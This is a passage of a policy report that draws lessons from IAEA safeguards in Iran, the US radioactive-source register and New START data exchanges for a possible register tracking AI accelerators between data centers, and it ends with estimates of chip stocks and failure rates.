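When a receipt enters the ledger, the program compares it with every shipment that doesn't yet have a match. A pair becomes a candidate only if the batch name and the element (uranium, for instance) agree and the areas correspond. Each candidate pair starts with a score of 1, and the program subtracts penalties for differences in weight, date and number of items. Users can choose how heavily each penalty counts and how large a difference to tolerate. The team initially set the tolerance for dates at 60 days.

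If the score is high enough, the program marks the entries as matched. Otherwise it marks them as a partial match and shows the discrepancies, which could help an inspector decide what to look at. When someone corrects an entry, the original stays in the ledger but is no longer used for matching.

A receipt with the wrong batch name never becomes a candidate in this design, so the scoring does not help with one of the most common complaints about matching. The program can also match a shipment that has an item missing. Suppose 24 fuel assemblies leave and 23 arrive, and the penalties for weight and count each equal the missing fraction, 1/24. The score is 1 − 0.042 − 0.042, or about 0.92, so with a threshold of 0.9 the program would mark the shipment as matched. For a shipment of 1,000 items with one missing, the score would be 0.998. Stricter settings could prevent this, but for things that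 people can count exactly, it is simpler to require the counts to agree.

The team also could not restrict access to records as they had planned. They wanted participants to see only that an area had submitted an entry on a certain date and whether the entry had a match, with weights and other details visible only to the IAEA and the states concerned. But their development tool applied the access rules to searches as well, so a state authority could find a match only among records it had permission to read. To make the prototype work, the team had to let every state authority read all the others' records, which they acknowledged would not be feasible in the real safeguards system. The tool also did not let two users work on the same ledger from separate computers, so the team never tested the prototype with several independent parties.

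Frazar and colleagues claim three benefits for the approach: matching in real time could reveal diversion sooner, the scores could guide inspections, and a tamper-evident record could increase confidence in the IAEA's conclusions. They acknowledge that existing workflow software could provide the first two, so only the tamper-evident record needs a blockchain. They did not test whether their program would match more real reports than the IAEA's software does.

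### Later prototypes

Other teams made more progress on both access and scale. Finland's regulator, the Stimson Center and the University of New South Wales launched a prototype called SLAFKA in March 2020. The Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA* explains that a facility can see only the material it holds or is being sent, while the regulator can see everything. In *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards*, Yu, Putra and colleagues (2021) tested a similar ledger, which also allowed detailed control over access, on a scenario with two states and their regulators. The failure at Pacific Northwest therefore seems to have come from the tool used there, not from shared ledgers in general.

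SLAFKA also keeps matching separate from verification. In the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial*, the sender records a shipment and the receiver records a receipt, but only the regulator can mark the material as verified, after physically inspecting it. This feature is worth copying because it stops people from mistaking two matching reports for an inspection.

The closest parallel to accelerator reporting is a prototype from Sandia National Laboratories that tracks individual uranium cylinders, described in *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum* (Pattengale and Farley, 2019). Each entry records the cylinder's unique number, whether it has left or arrived, the place, the time and who is reporting. Pattengale and Farley simulated 75,000 of these events at 11 facilities, which they estimated to be about half a year of the world's traffic, and the system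 handled them easily. At the end of the simulation, it showed 106 cylinders in transit.

Pattengale and Farley acknowledge that an ordinary database could do essentially the same job. They think the ledger is valuable because it makes shared records harder for facilities to manipulate. They also assume that every cylinder has a unique, human-readable number, and a ledger can't help if someone moves that number to another cylinder.

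### Matching transfers of accelerators

An ordinary database would probably be enough for a national register of accelerators, since the companies already have to trust the regulator that runs it. A shared ledger makes more sense between governments that suspect each other of changing the records. In either case, experience with nuclear transfers suggests that the quality of the identifiers matters more than the type of database.

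The sender could create a transfer number and a list of serial numbers, and the receiver would use the same transfer number in its report. If a company ships 64 accelerators and 63 arrive, the software can use the serial numbers to close the records for those 63 and leave the missing one open. If 64 arrive but one is a substitute, a system that only counts would report a perfect match, while one that compares serial numbers would show that one accelerator is missing and another was never sent. The comparison doesn't need a score, and a 60-day tolerance would be far too long because the hardware could be running somewhere else in the meantime.

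Accelerators are also easier to match than uranium, because two honest readings of a serial number should agree exactly, while two measurements of a cylinder may not. The receiver can therefore copy the transfer number but scan the accelerators itself, ideally before seeing the sender's list. The software can still match the reports automatically, and a match is then some evidence that somebody at the destination had the hardware in front of them. A dishonest owner of both sites could still give the sender's list to the receiving site, so inspectors would need to scan some of the accelerators too.

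## What happened when Iran stopped reporting

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974 and has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025, and Iran has not told the agency what became of the uranium there, some of which was close to weapons grade.

Iran and the agency had an older dispute about a transfer inside the country. Iran reported that transfer but got the amount wrong.

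### A shortfall that changed places

Between 1995 and 2000, the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran ran uranium metal production experiments that Iran did not declare at the time. Solid waste from the experiments and some pieces of metal later went to a conversion plant at Isfahan, where staff dissolved them. In March 2022, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), inspectors verified the dissolution of 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium at Isfahan and found less uranium than Iran had declared. The agency gave no figure for the shortfall.

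Iran agreed there was a shortfall. In February 2024 it sent corrected accounting reports, which put less uranium in the waste than it had declared in 2003 and 2004. This settled the accounts at Isfahan but opened a gap in the laboratory's accounts in Tehran. To use made-up figures, suppose the laboratory had 100 kilograms, reported shipping 90 and kept 10, but the plant at Isfahan found only 85. Correcting the shipment to 85 leaves 5 kilograms unaccounted for at the laboratory.

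| Shipment on the books | Laboratory should have | Laboratory has | Isfahan should have | Isfahan has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 kg (original report) | 10 kg | 10 kg | 90 kg | 85 kg |
| 85 kg (corrected report) | 15 kg | 10 kg | 85 kg | 85 kg |

The correction moved the missing 5 kilograms from one set of accounts to the other. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that uranium was now unaccounted for at the laboratory, and that measurement errors could not explain the amount.

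Inspectors discovered the error in Iran's declaration roughly two decades later, and only because they checked the material itself. The same thing could happen with accelerators. If a company corrects a transfer report from 64 accelerators to 63, the receiving data center's records will match its stock, but the sender should then have one more accelerator on its floor. A regulator that accepts the correction without checking the sender's stock has not confirmed where that accelerator is.

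### Thirteen days in June

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee its work, found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iran that day. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

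The agency assessed that the attacks affected seven facilities that held declared nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told an emergency board meeting that Iran must declare "any transfer of nuclear materials from a safeguarded facility to another location in Iran", according to TASS's *Iran obligated to inform IAEA about moves nuclear fuel to other sites*. This was the ordinary rule on domestic transfers, and the agency holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

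Under the ordinary rule, however, a report on a movement on 12 June would not have been due until 30 July, so Iran could have said nothing during the bombing and for five weeks afterwards without missing the deadline. The special report on possible losses was due sooner, "without delay".

Iran sent no such report. On 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law allows Iran's Supreme National Security Council to withhold inspections until certain security conditions are met, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

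### What the agency knew on the first day

The IAEA still has a quite precise estimate of how much enriched uranium Iran had when the attacks began. It puts the total on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of the latter, or about 98 percent. The rest of the estimate is based on information from Iran and the plants' past operating records.

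At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock is more than ten significant quantities. The 8 kilograms that the agency had not verified contains less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, so uncertainty about the original amount is a minor part of the problem.

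The IAEA's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. The agency reminded Iran of this goal on 30 July 2025, when verification was already overdue, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By mid-November 2026 it had gone 17 months without verifying Iran's stock.

Successive reports repeat the figure of 440.9 kilograms, which is always an estimate of the stock on 13 June 2025. The agency still used that date in its report of 1 September 2026 and could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Good accounts provide a list of what to look for after a breakdown, but they don't show where the material is now.

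### Losing continuity of knowledge

Inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing where verified material is and that nobody has altered it, so that they don't have to remeasure everything on every visit. For example, they might measure the uranium in a cylinder once and then seal it. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the old measurement still holds. If they can't check the seal for too long, they know only what was in the cylinder on the day they measured it. In November 2025 the IAEA said that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed facilities.

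Continuity can also fail without a war. The agency had cameras in workshops at Isfahan that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The cameras needed servicing at least every three months. The agency asked Iran for access in April 2024 and again in May. Inspectors serviced the cameras on 21 May, but the recordings stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. The agency has also had no access since February 2021 to verify the production and assembly of centrifuges, and it can no longer give any figure for how many Iran has. Centrifuges may be a closer parallel to accelerators than uranium is, since they are built in factories and can be installed elsewhere.

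Regaining continuity would be easier for accelerators in one way, because inspectors could read the serial numbers again. But full continuity would be impossible to regain, because accelerators can run while nobody is watching, and finding them intact does not undo whatever they computed. If the uranium were found sealed and unaltered, by contrast, most of the worry about the missing months would go away. Ten thousand accelerators out of sight for 518 days, as the uranium was between 13 June 2025 and 13 November 2026, could supply about 124 million chip-hours.

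### Seventeen months of letters

Iran still had not submitted its accounting reports when it signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on 9 September 2025. The agreement set out procedures for inspections and notifications. Iran promised a report on the bombed facilities and their material "at the earliest possible time".

The Cairo agreement lasted 72 days. Iran let inspectors into some undamaged facilities, and in November the agency acknowledged that Iran had begun to provide accounting reports and access for these. Newsday reported that by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. But Iran never submitted the report on the bombed sites. On 20 November 2025 the board adopted a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

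In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no diversion had occurred. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency again stopped its inspections. It returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June but received no information about other facilities during that reporting period. In its annual safeguards report for 2025, the agency could not draw a conclusion about Iran's previously declared material, as the board noted in June (IAEA, 2026).

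That month a settlement briefly looked possible. The warring sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), and Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). By September the agency still had no access to the bombed sites and no information about them. Its board then voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, reported that nobody expected China or Russia to support new penalties there.

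In November 2026, the agency reported that it still did not know the exact location of the plant that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi told the board that Bushehr was the only site his inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

Because Iran was required to report, the agency could name the article Iran had breached, and governments could vote on the breach without first proving that Iran had hidden anything. Without that duty, Iran's silence would have been suspicious but lawful. However, the referral took almost 15 months, and it did not help anyone reach the uranium.

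Iran's case tests whether a government will still meet its duty to report when it thinks its safety depends on not reporting. It is a poor guide to ordinary years, because most states that report to the IAEA are not at war. The 95 percent match rate for domestic transfers is better evidence of how those states behave.

### Did the uranium move?

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent had been stored. Iran could have been removing uranium, or workers could have been clearing debris or reinforcing the entrance. In March Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the complex. By 18 November he was saying that the agency could not determine the uranium's location or condition without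 access, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Глава МАГАТЭ заявил* (2026).

None of this establishes that Iran moved the uranium after the attacks. If it didn't, it may not owe any transfer reports for the stock. It would still owe the special report on the bombed facilities, so it would be in breach either way. Under a system that required only transfer reports, Iran's silence might not have been a breach. Accelerator rules would need equivalents of both the transfer report and the special report, plus regular reports even when nothing has changed, as Euratom requires.

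### Reports that an attacker could use

Iran has a serious argument for not reporting. In November 2026 it told IAEA members that it had no "solid guarantee" against the use of inspection findings for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran pointed out that the United States sits on the agency's board and would inevitably learn what inspectors found. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. An Iranian deputy foreign minister claimed that the requested inspections were mainly meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

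Iran also objected to the agency's public statements. Grossi told journalists that the 60 percent uranium was still there, some of it under rubble and some not. Iran's mission in Vienna called his remarks an unauthorized disclosure of safeguards information, according to *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*, a report from the Iranian news agency IMNA. The complaint has some merit, because the IAEA's own June 2026 report, which is now public, names the tunnel complex and the kinds of uranium that had been in it.

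Iran's practical argument is weaker. The four Western powers that pressed Iran in November cited Grossi as saying no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites. Iran also let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026, after reporting several attacks on that site. Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been publicly known for years before June 2025, so nobody needed a safeguards report to find them.

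That last point doesn't help with material that has moved since. If Iran took uranium out of Isfahan to protect it from bombs, the new location would be valuable to an attacker because it was secret, and an honest transfer report would reveal it. The duty to report is therefore hardest to accept when a movement matters most. But not reporting also has risks. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that without inspectors, governments must rely on their own intelligence and have no agreed facts to negotiate from. An adversary that can't rule out a secret stock may well act as if one exists.

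Any register of strategic assets has this problem, including one for accelerators. Large data centers are hard to hide, so the reports would reveal few new addresses, but they would show how many accelerators each site holds. An attacker could use those counts to choose which five of forty buildings to hit. A government that feared an attack might scatter its accelerators among small, inconspicuous sites, and an inspectorate would most want to hear about those transfers.

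Limits on who reads the reports, and when, could reduce the danger. But it would be wise to agree on these limits in peacetime, along with the obligations a state still has if somebody bombs its data centers. Iran and the IAEA tried to write such rules three months after the first attacks, when neither had much reason to trust the other.

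## Registers that follow single items within a country

A register of single items identifies each fuel assembly in a store, whereas batch accounts may record only how many there are. The United States keeps such a register for dangerous radioactive sources. Until 2023 it also exchanged data with Russia on individual long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Both systems are closer to a register of accelerators than accounts of uranium powder are.

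### Radioactive sources in the United States

A sealed source is a capsule of radioactive material, used for example in hospital equipment that treats tumors. The US government worries that someone could put a strong one in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says its National Source Tracking System (NSTS) tracks more than 76,000 such sources, held by about 1,400 licensees. Most contain cobalt-60.

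The rule that set up the register, published in the Federal Register (2006), makes manufacturers give every tracked source a unique serial number. It also required licensees to declare the tracked sources they already had. They must report each time they make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of a source, by the close of the next business day according to eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, the text in force in July 2026. The sender and the receiver both give the maker, model and serial number. The sender adds an estimated arrival date, so the regulator knows when a missing report of receipt becomes suspicious.

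The reporting does not seem to be much work. The NRC expects 17,825 reports a year from 977 respondents, taking 2,181 hours in total, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*. That comes to about 18 reports per respondent and seven minutes per report. The number of reports doesn't measure how many sources move, because one report can list many sources and some reports only confirm the yearly inventory.

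### Moves that licensees don't have to report

A hospital group that moves a source between two sites under one license doesn't have to report the move to the NSTS. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System* only encourages licensees to update the location if the source will stay at the new site for an extended period. If the two sites have separate licenses, the group must report the transfer, even if the source comes back the same day.

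The rule presumably works this way because the NSTS is mainly meant to show who is responsible for a source. But an AI company might well hold all its data centers under one license. A register of accelerators copied from the NSTS would then leave out every movement between them. Regulators could avoid this by issuing a license for each building, or by requiring a report whenever an accelerator's address changes.

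The NRC also exempts most trips to temporary jobsites, which makes sense for a radiographer who takes a source out to X-ray welds. A similar exemption for accelerators would make it easier for a data center to hide missing ones by borrowing a thousand others for the week of an inspection.

### The January count

Every January, licensees compare the sources they have with the register's list, correct any differences, and confirm by the 31st that the list is right. They also have five business days to fix any error they discover. But a licensee that forgets to report a transfer in February might not notice the omission until the following January. If another party was involved, its report could reveal the omission sooner.

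Sources also move during the count. In 2011 the NRC told licensees that January transfers could make a list differ from an earlier one, and that they should go ahead if the list was correct on the date it was generated. A data center that receives hardware every week would need a similar cutoff date.

The NRC and state regulators check compliance during their routine inspections, and violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

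In 2006, before the NSTS opened, the NRC's inspector general warned that the analysis behind it relied on unreliable data from an interim database, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2006). The same office's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (August 2010) recommended looking at other ways to give licensees online access, such as issuing smart cards only to certain types of licensee. The system now offers one-time passwords, though enrolling still involves a notary. These are useful warnings about starting data and clumsy logins, but they don't show what share of reports is late or wrong.

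Another criticism is that the NSTS covers only the two most dangerous categories of source. According to the NRC, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended adding Category 3. The NRC's guidance still lists only Categories 1 and 2. A threshold based on the strength of each source can miss someone who collects many weaker ones, and a threshold based on the performance of each accelerator would have the same gap.

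Sources also drop out of the register automatically as they decay. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity every 5.27 years, so a source at four times the threshold falls to the threshold after about ten and a half years. The system then changes the source's status but keeps its data. Accelerators become outdated without getting any slower, so a regulator would have to decide when to stop tracking an old model. It should be careful, because ten thousand old accelerators can still do a lot of computation.

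### Missiles and bombers under New START

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side gave every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty a unique identifier that it could not change. The United States planned to use tail numbers as the identifiers for its bombers.

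The two governments exchanged full databases every six months. Between exchanges, each had five days to report a change, including the movement of a missile from one of its own facilities to another. The treaty required at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left a factory, so that the other side could watch by satellite. Bombers move too often for this, so a government had to report a bomber's visit to another location only if it lasted more than 24 hours.

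The form for reporting a change, published by the Defense Department, has fields for the type of item, its identifier, the place with coordinates, the date, and the new total there. It has room for two changes, so if a missile goes from a base to a repair plant within the five days, one notification can lower the total at the base and raise it at the plant. Nobody then has to match a shipment with a receipt, but the receiver also makes no separate statement. That matters little when both places belong to the same armed forces.

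Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country, normally within four hours, which left little time to rearrange anything. Suppose a base should hold missiles 101 to 110, but 107 is missing and the base has borrowed 212 to fill the gap. The count would still be ten, so an inspector would have to read the identifiers to notice that 212 belongs somewhere else.

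This wasn't foolproof, because each side applied its own identifiers. A government could in principle have painted 107 on another missile. It would still have had to hide the missing one, though, and a missile is harder to hide than an accelerator because it is much bigger.

The two countries had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2020 the totals stood at 19,852 notifications and 328 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. That is roughly 2,200 notifications a year, or six a day, though many concerned launches or other matters rather than movements.

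For comparison, in March 2012 the two sides had 1,040 and 881 launchers and bombers, according to the State Department. The system therefore produced a little over one notification a year for each of them. (Missiles had their own identifiers, so the number of objects on the lists was larger.)

### How the exchange ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The notifications continued for almost three more years. On 28 February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, as the State Department (2025) reported.

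The United States considered the suspension legally invalid. In June 2023 it stopped sending most of its own notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but it continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The State Department (2023) explained that most notifications exist to help each side verify compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections." By then neither country was receiving those notifications or inspecting the other's sites.

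New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. In November 2026 the two arsenals still had no binding limits, and President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, according to Averre's *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026). The latest step is a plan for the three countries to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

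New START is the best precedent for two rival powers telling each other about movements inside their own borders, which neither does under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It worked for 12 years, and each side had a reason to keep reporting, since it could lose the other's reports if it stopped. Iran lost no such information when it stopped reporting to the IAEA. But this incentive wasn't enough once relations had collapsed over the war in Ukraine, and I see little reason to expect it to work better for accelerators.

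### Batch accounts and item registers compared

| | Inventory change report | NSTS | New START (while it worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Batch | Sealed source with a serial number | Missile or bomber with an identifier |
| What triggers a report of a move | Material leaves a material balance area | Source passes to another license | Item leaves or reaches a facility |
| Report due for a move on 28 March | 30 April | Next business day | 2 April |
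| Who receives it | IAEA, through the state authority | National regulator | The other government |
| Items followed | Varies, since a batch can hold many items | More than 76,000 | About 1,900 launchers and bombers, plus missiles |
| Yearly volume | About 900,000 transactions | About 18,000 reports | About 2,200 notifications |

The batch system handles by far the most entries and is the slowest and least specific about which object moved. Faster reporting by item may still be possible at a larger scale, because the deadlines differ partly with each system's purpose. A stolen cobalt source could hurt people within days, while the IAEA's monthly reports support inspections that take place over a year.

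### A million items instead of two thousand

A single large AI data center can hold more accelerators than there are sources in the NSTS. Some features of the older systems would not work at that scale. The New START form, for instance, has a three-digit field for the number of items, which is too short for a shipment of 1,000 accelerators.

Such limits are easy to fix. A company that moved 8,000 accelerators and filed a separate report for each would spend more than 900 hours on paperwork, at the NSTS average of seven minutes per report. If it uploaded one file with all 8,000 serial numbers, as the NSTS already allows large manufacturers to do, most of the work would be reading the numbers off the hardware.

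Errors are a harder problem. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, a register of 76,000 sources has 76 wrong entries, and a regulator can telephone 76 licensees. A register of a million accelerators has 1,000 wrong entries, as many as the number of accelerators the cheating state hid in the example of North and South. A few hundred unexplained accelerators might be routine, even though one unexplained missile would have caused a diplomatic incident.

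At that scale, an item register starts to have the same problem as a plant that handles uranium powder, where honest error can be as large as a diversion. Unlike many measurement errors, a wrong serial number can be traced and corrected. The regulator would still need to decide how many unresolved cases it can tolerate at one site, and to look for patterns, such as a company whose missing accelerators are all of the newest model.

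### Private owners

Under New START, each government reported on weapons that its own forces controlled. Most accelerators belong to companies, so a government would have to collect data from them before it could share any. The NSTS is the better model for collecting it, but the NRC already knew whom to ask, because anyone who possessed a tracked source needed a specific license. A government setting up a register of accelerators would first have to identify the owners.

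Companies would also worry about competitors, who could learn a lot from where a rival sends its hardware. Mainly for security reasons, the NRC treats its data as sensitive and gives access only to people who need it. Under New START, each government saw everything on the other's list, but neither could publish the site diagrams without the other's agreement. A company might accept an arrangement like the NRC's but fight one like New START's, particularly if the foreign government has AI companies of its own.

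### Parts inside a box

Technicians replace accelerators far more often than armies replace missiles, often without moving the server that holds them. So the register has to track either the server or the accelerators in it.

Both older systems had to decide when to rely on an item's container instead of the item itself. When several radioactive sources share a holder, and the holder and sources all have serial numbers, the NRC recommends entering the holder as one source. New START let inspectors read a copy of a missile's identifier on the outside of its canister so that no one had to unpack the missile.

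Inspectors can check a server quickly from the outside, but if a register listed only servers, an owner could remove eight accelerators from one and the register would not change. Listing the accelerators inside each server would prevent this, but the register would need an update after every repair. With such a register, inspectors could check most servers from the outside and open a few at random.

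Frequent replacement also means that many accelerators leave the register for good, which makes false reports of scrapping an attractive way to hide diversion. Disposal reports to the NSTS must include the date and method of disposal, the waste manifest and the container number. A source recorded as lost, stolen or exported becomes active again under its old serial number if it turns up. Accelerators would need both rules, since inspectors will not look for a working chip that its owner has reported as scrapped.

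## How often accelerators move between data centers

To compare accelerator movements with the yearly volumes in the older systems, we have to estimate them from how many accelerators exist, how often they fail and how long owners keep them in one place. There is decent evidence on the number of accelerators, some on failure rates and very little on how long they stay in one place.

### The stock and the sites

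By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. The figure counts deliveries, so it includes chips not yet installed. It also includes retired chips, and most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. The total has grown since then, with Broadcom shipping about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

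Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter. A register could therefore cover most accelerators by including five firms, far fewer than the NRC deals with for radioactive sources. Of the capacity sold since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

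Epoch AI measures data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the hardware's peak performance. The largest on its list in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1,475,000. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), owns it. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was second with 1,019,000.

The 99 sites on the list hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If the remaining capacity were in data centers a tenth the average size of those listed, there would be about 1,200 smaller sites, or between 260 and 2,300 across the confidence interval. A regulator would have the most trouble finding these smaller sites.

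As with uranium, the amount of movement counted depends partly on who draws the boundaries. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator. By that definition, moving racks between two such buildings 8 kilometers apart is not a move between data centers, but it would be if each building were its own accounting area.

The racks at Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, hold 64 H100s each, according to Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster*. The 1,000 accelerators missing in the example of North and South would fill only about 16 racks of that size, or about 14 of the slightly larger NVL72 racks.

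### Why outside estimates miss movements

Epoch AI usually can't count the chips at a site, so it counts cooling units in satellite images, uses them to estimate how much power the computers could use, and divides by the power each chip needs. It checks the result against permits and company statements. Its power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

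That is good enough to rank data centers, but not to detect a missing shipment. A site that Epoch AI estimates at 100 megawatts could easily have 80 or 130, while a thousand accelerators at 1,000 watts each, plus the equipment around them, need less than 2 megawatts.

The capacity estimates in the timeline of Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* could mislead someone who read them as a count of the chips on site. The estimate fell from 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 to 209,000 in September, and returned to 276,000 by November. It probably fell because the cooling changed, not because a quarter of the hardware left. The September entry mentions that some chillers had been removed and that cooling towers were being built, but it doesn't mention any chips leaving.

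### Deliveries, relocations and repairs

Every accelerator is shipped at least once, from the factory to its first data center, often through a company that assembles servers. This delivery creates the first entry in the receiving site's accounts, though it isn't a movement between data centers. Chips may then wait weeks or months before they are running, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A register would have to cover assemblers and warehouses too, or hundreds of thousands of new accelerators could go unrecorded.

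Relocating a whole cluster is different because the hardware is already in use. Epoch AI's data on sales, owners and sites don't track chips between buildings, so they can't show how often clusters move. In one well-documented handover, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 GPUs, but the GPUs are still in Memphis and SpaceXAI still owns them.

SpaceXAI had already shifted its main training work to Colossus 2, according to a report by the financial firm Mirae Asset that Tom's Hardware cites. Colossus 2 is in the same city, so moving the old hardware there would have been about as easy as any relocation could be, but the company rented it out in place. This is only one case, but it suggests that owners won't move a big cluster just because they have shifted their main work to a newer one.

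Failures are a better-studied reason to remove an accelerator. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, it logged 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. GPU failures caused 148 of them, and failures of the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Scaled up to a year, that gives

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 failures per 100 GPUs.

Many of these failures would not require sending hardware to a repair shop. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, distinguishes faults that require a reset, repair or replacement from faults that leave the hardware usable. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes fixed 73 percent. These shares cover failures of all kinds, but if they also hold for Meta's GPU failures, between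 2.4 and 7 percent of accelerators a year have a fault that a restart can't fix. The share that leaves the building is probably lower, because a reset sometimes fixes the fault.

IBM's failure rate may be similar or much higher. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. It isn't clear what the percentage refers to. If it refers to servers with eight accelerators, and each failure involves one faulty accelerator, the rate is 3 to 7.5 percent of accelerators a year. If it refers to individual accelerators, the annual rate is 24 to 60 percent.

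Counting the machines that operators pull out of a training run wouldn't show how often accelerators move between data centers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, warns that operators also exclude machines that are slow or only suspected of being faulty, some of which have nothing wrong with them.

Owners keep spare capacity so that work can continue when accelerators fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large system, to project that a bigger one would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity. If the spares are in the same building, a technician can replace a failed accelerator without any transfer, and only the broken one eventually leaves. If a company keeps one pool of spares for ten data centers, most replacements have to be moved between sites.

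### Resale and retirement

Sources disagree about how long owners keep accelerators. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that their useful life is one to three years, rather than the five or six that companies use in their accounts. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

Owners can also retire hardware that still works. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that the Titan supercomputer could have kept running, but spending the money and maintenance effort on its successor, Summit, was more profitable. Such retirements would remove thousands of chips at once, while failed parts are removed steadily, in small numbers.

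Operators may give old accelerators less demanding work before retiring them. In a six-year scheme that SiliconANGLE describes, a chip trains large models for two years, answers users' requests for two more, and then does work that can wait. At each change, the chip could move to a new building or owner, but it could equally stay in the same rack and run new software, as the chips at Colossus 1 did.

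Of the secondhand flows discussed here, only smuggling has a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. These shipments cross borders, where export rules apply, so they don't count as domestic movements. But they show that large numbers of accelerators can end up somewhere other than the destination on their paperwork.

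### A low and a high estimate

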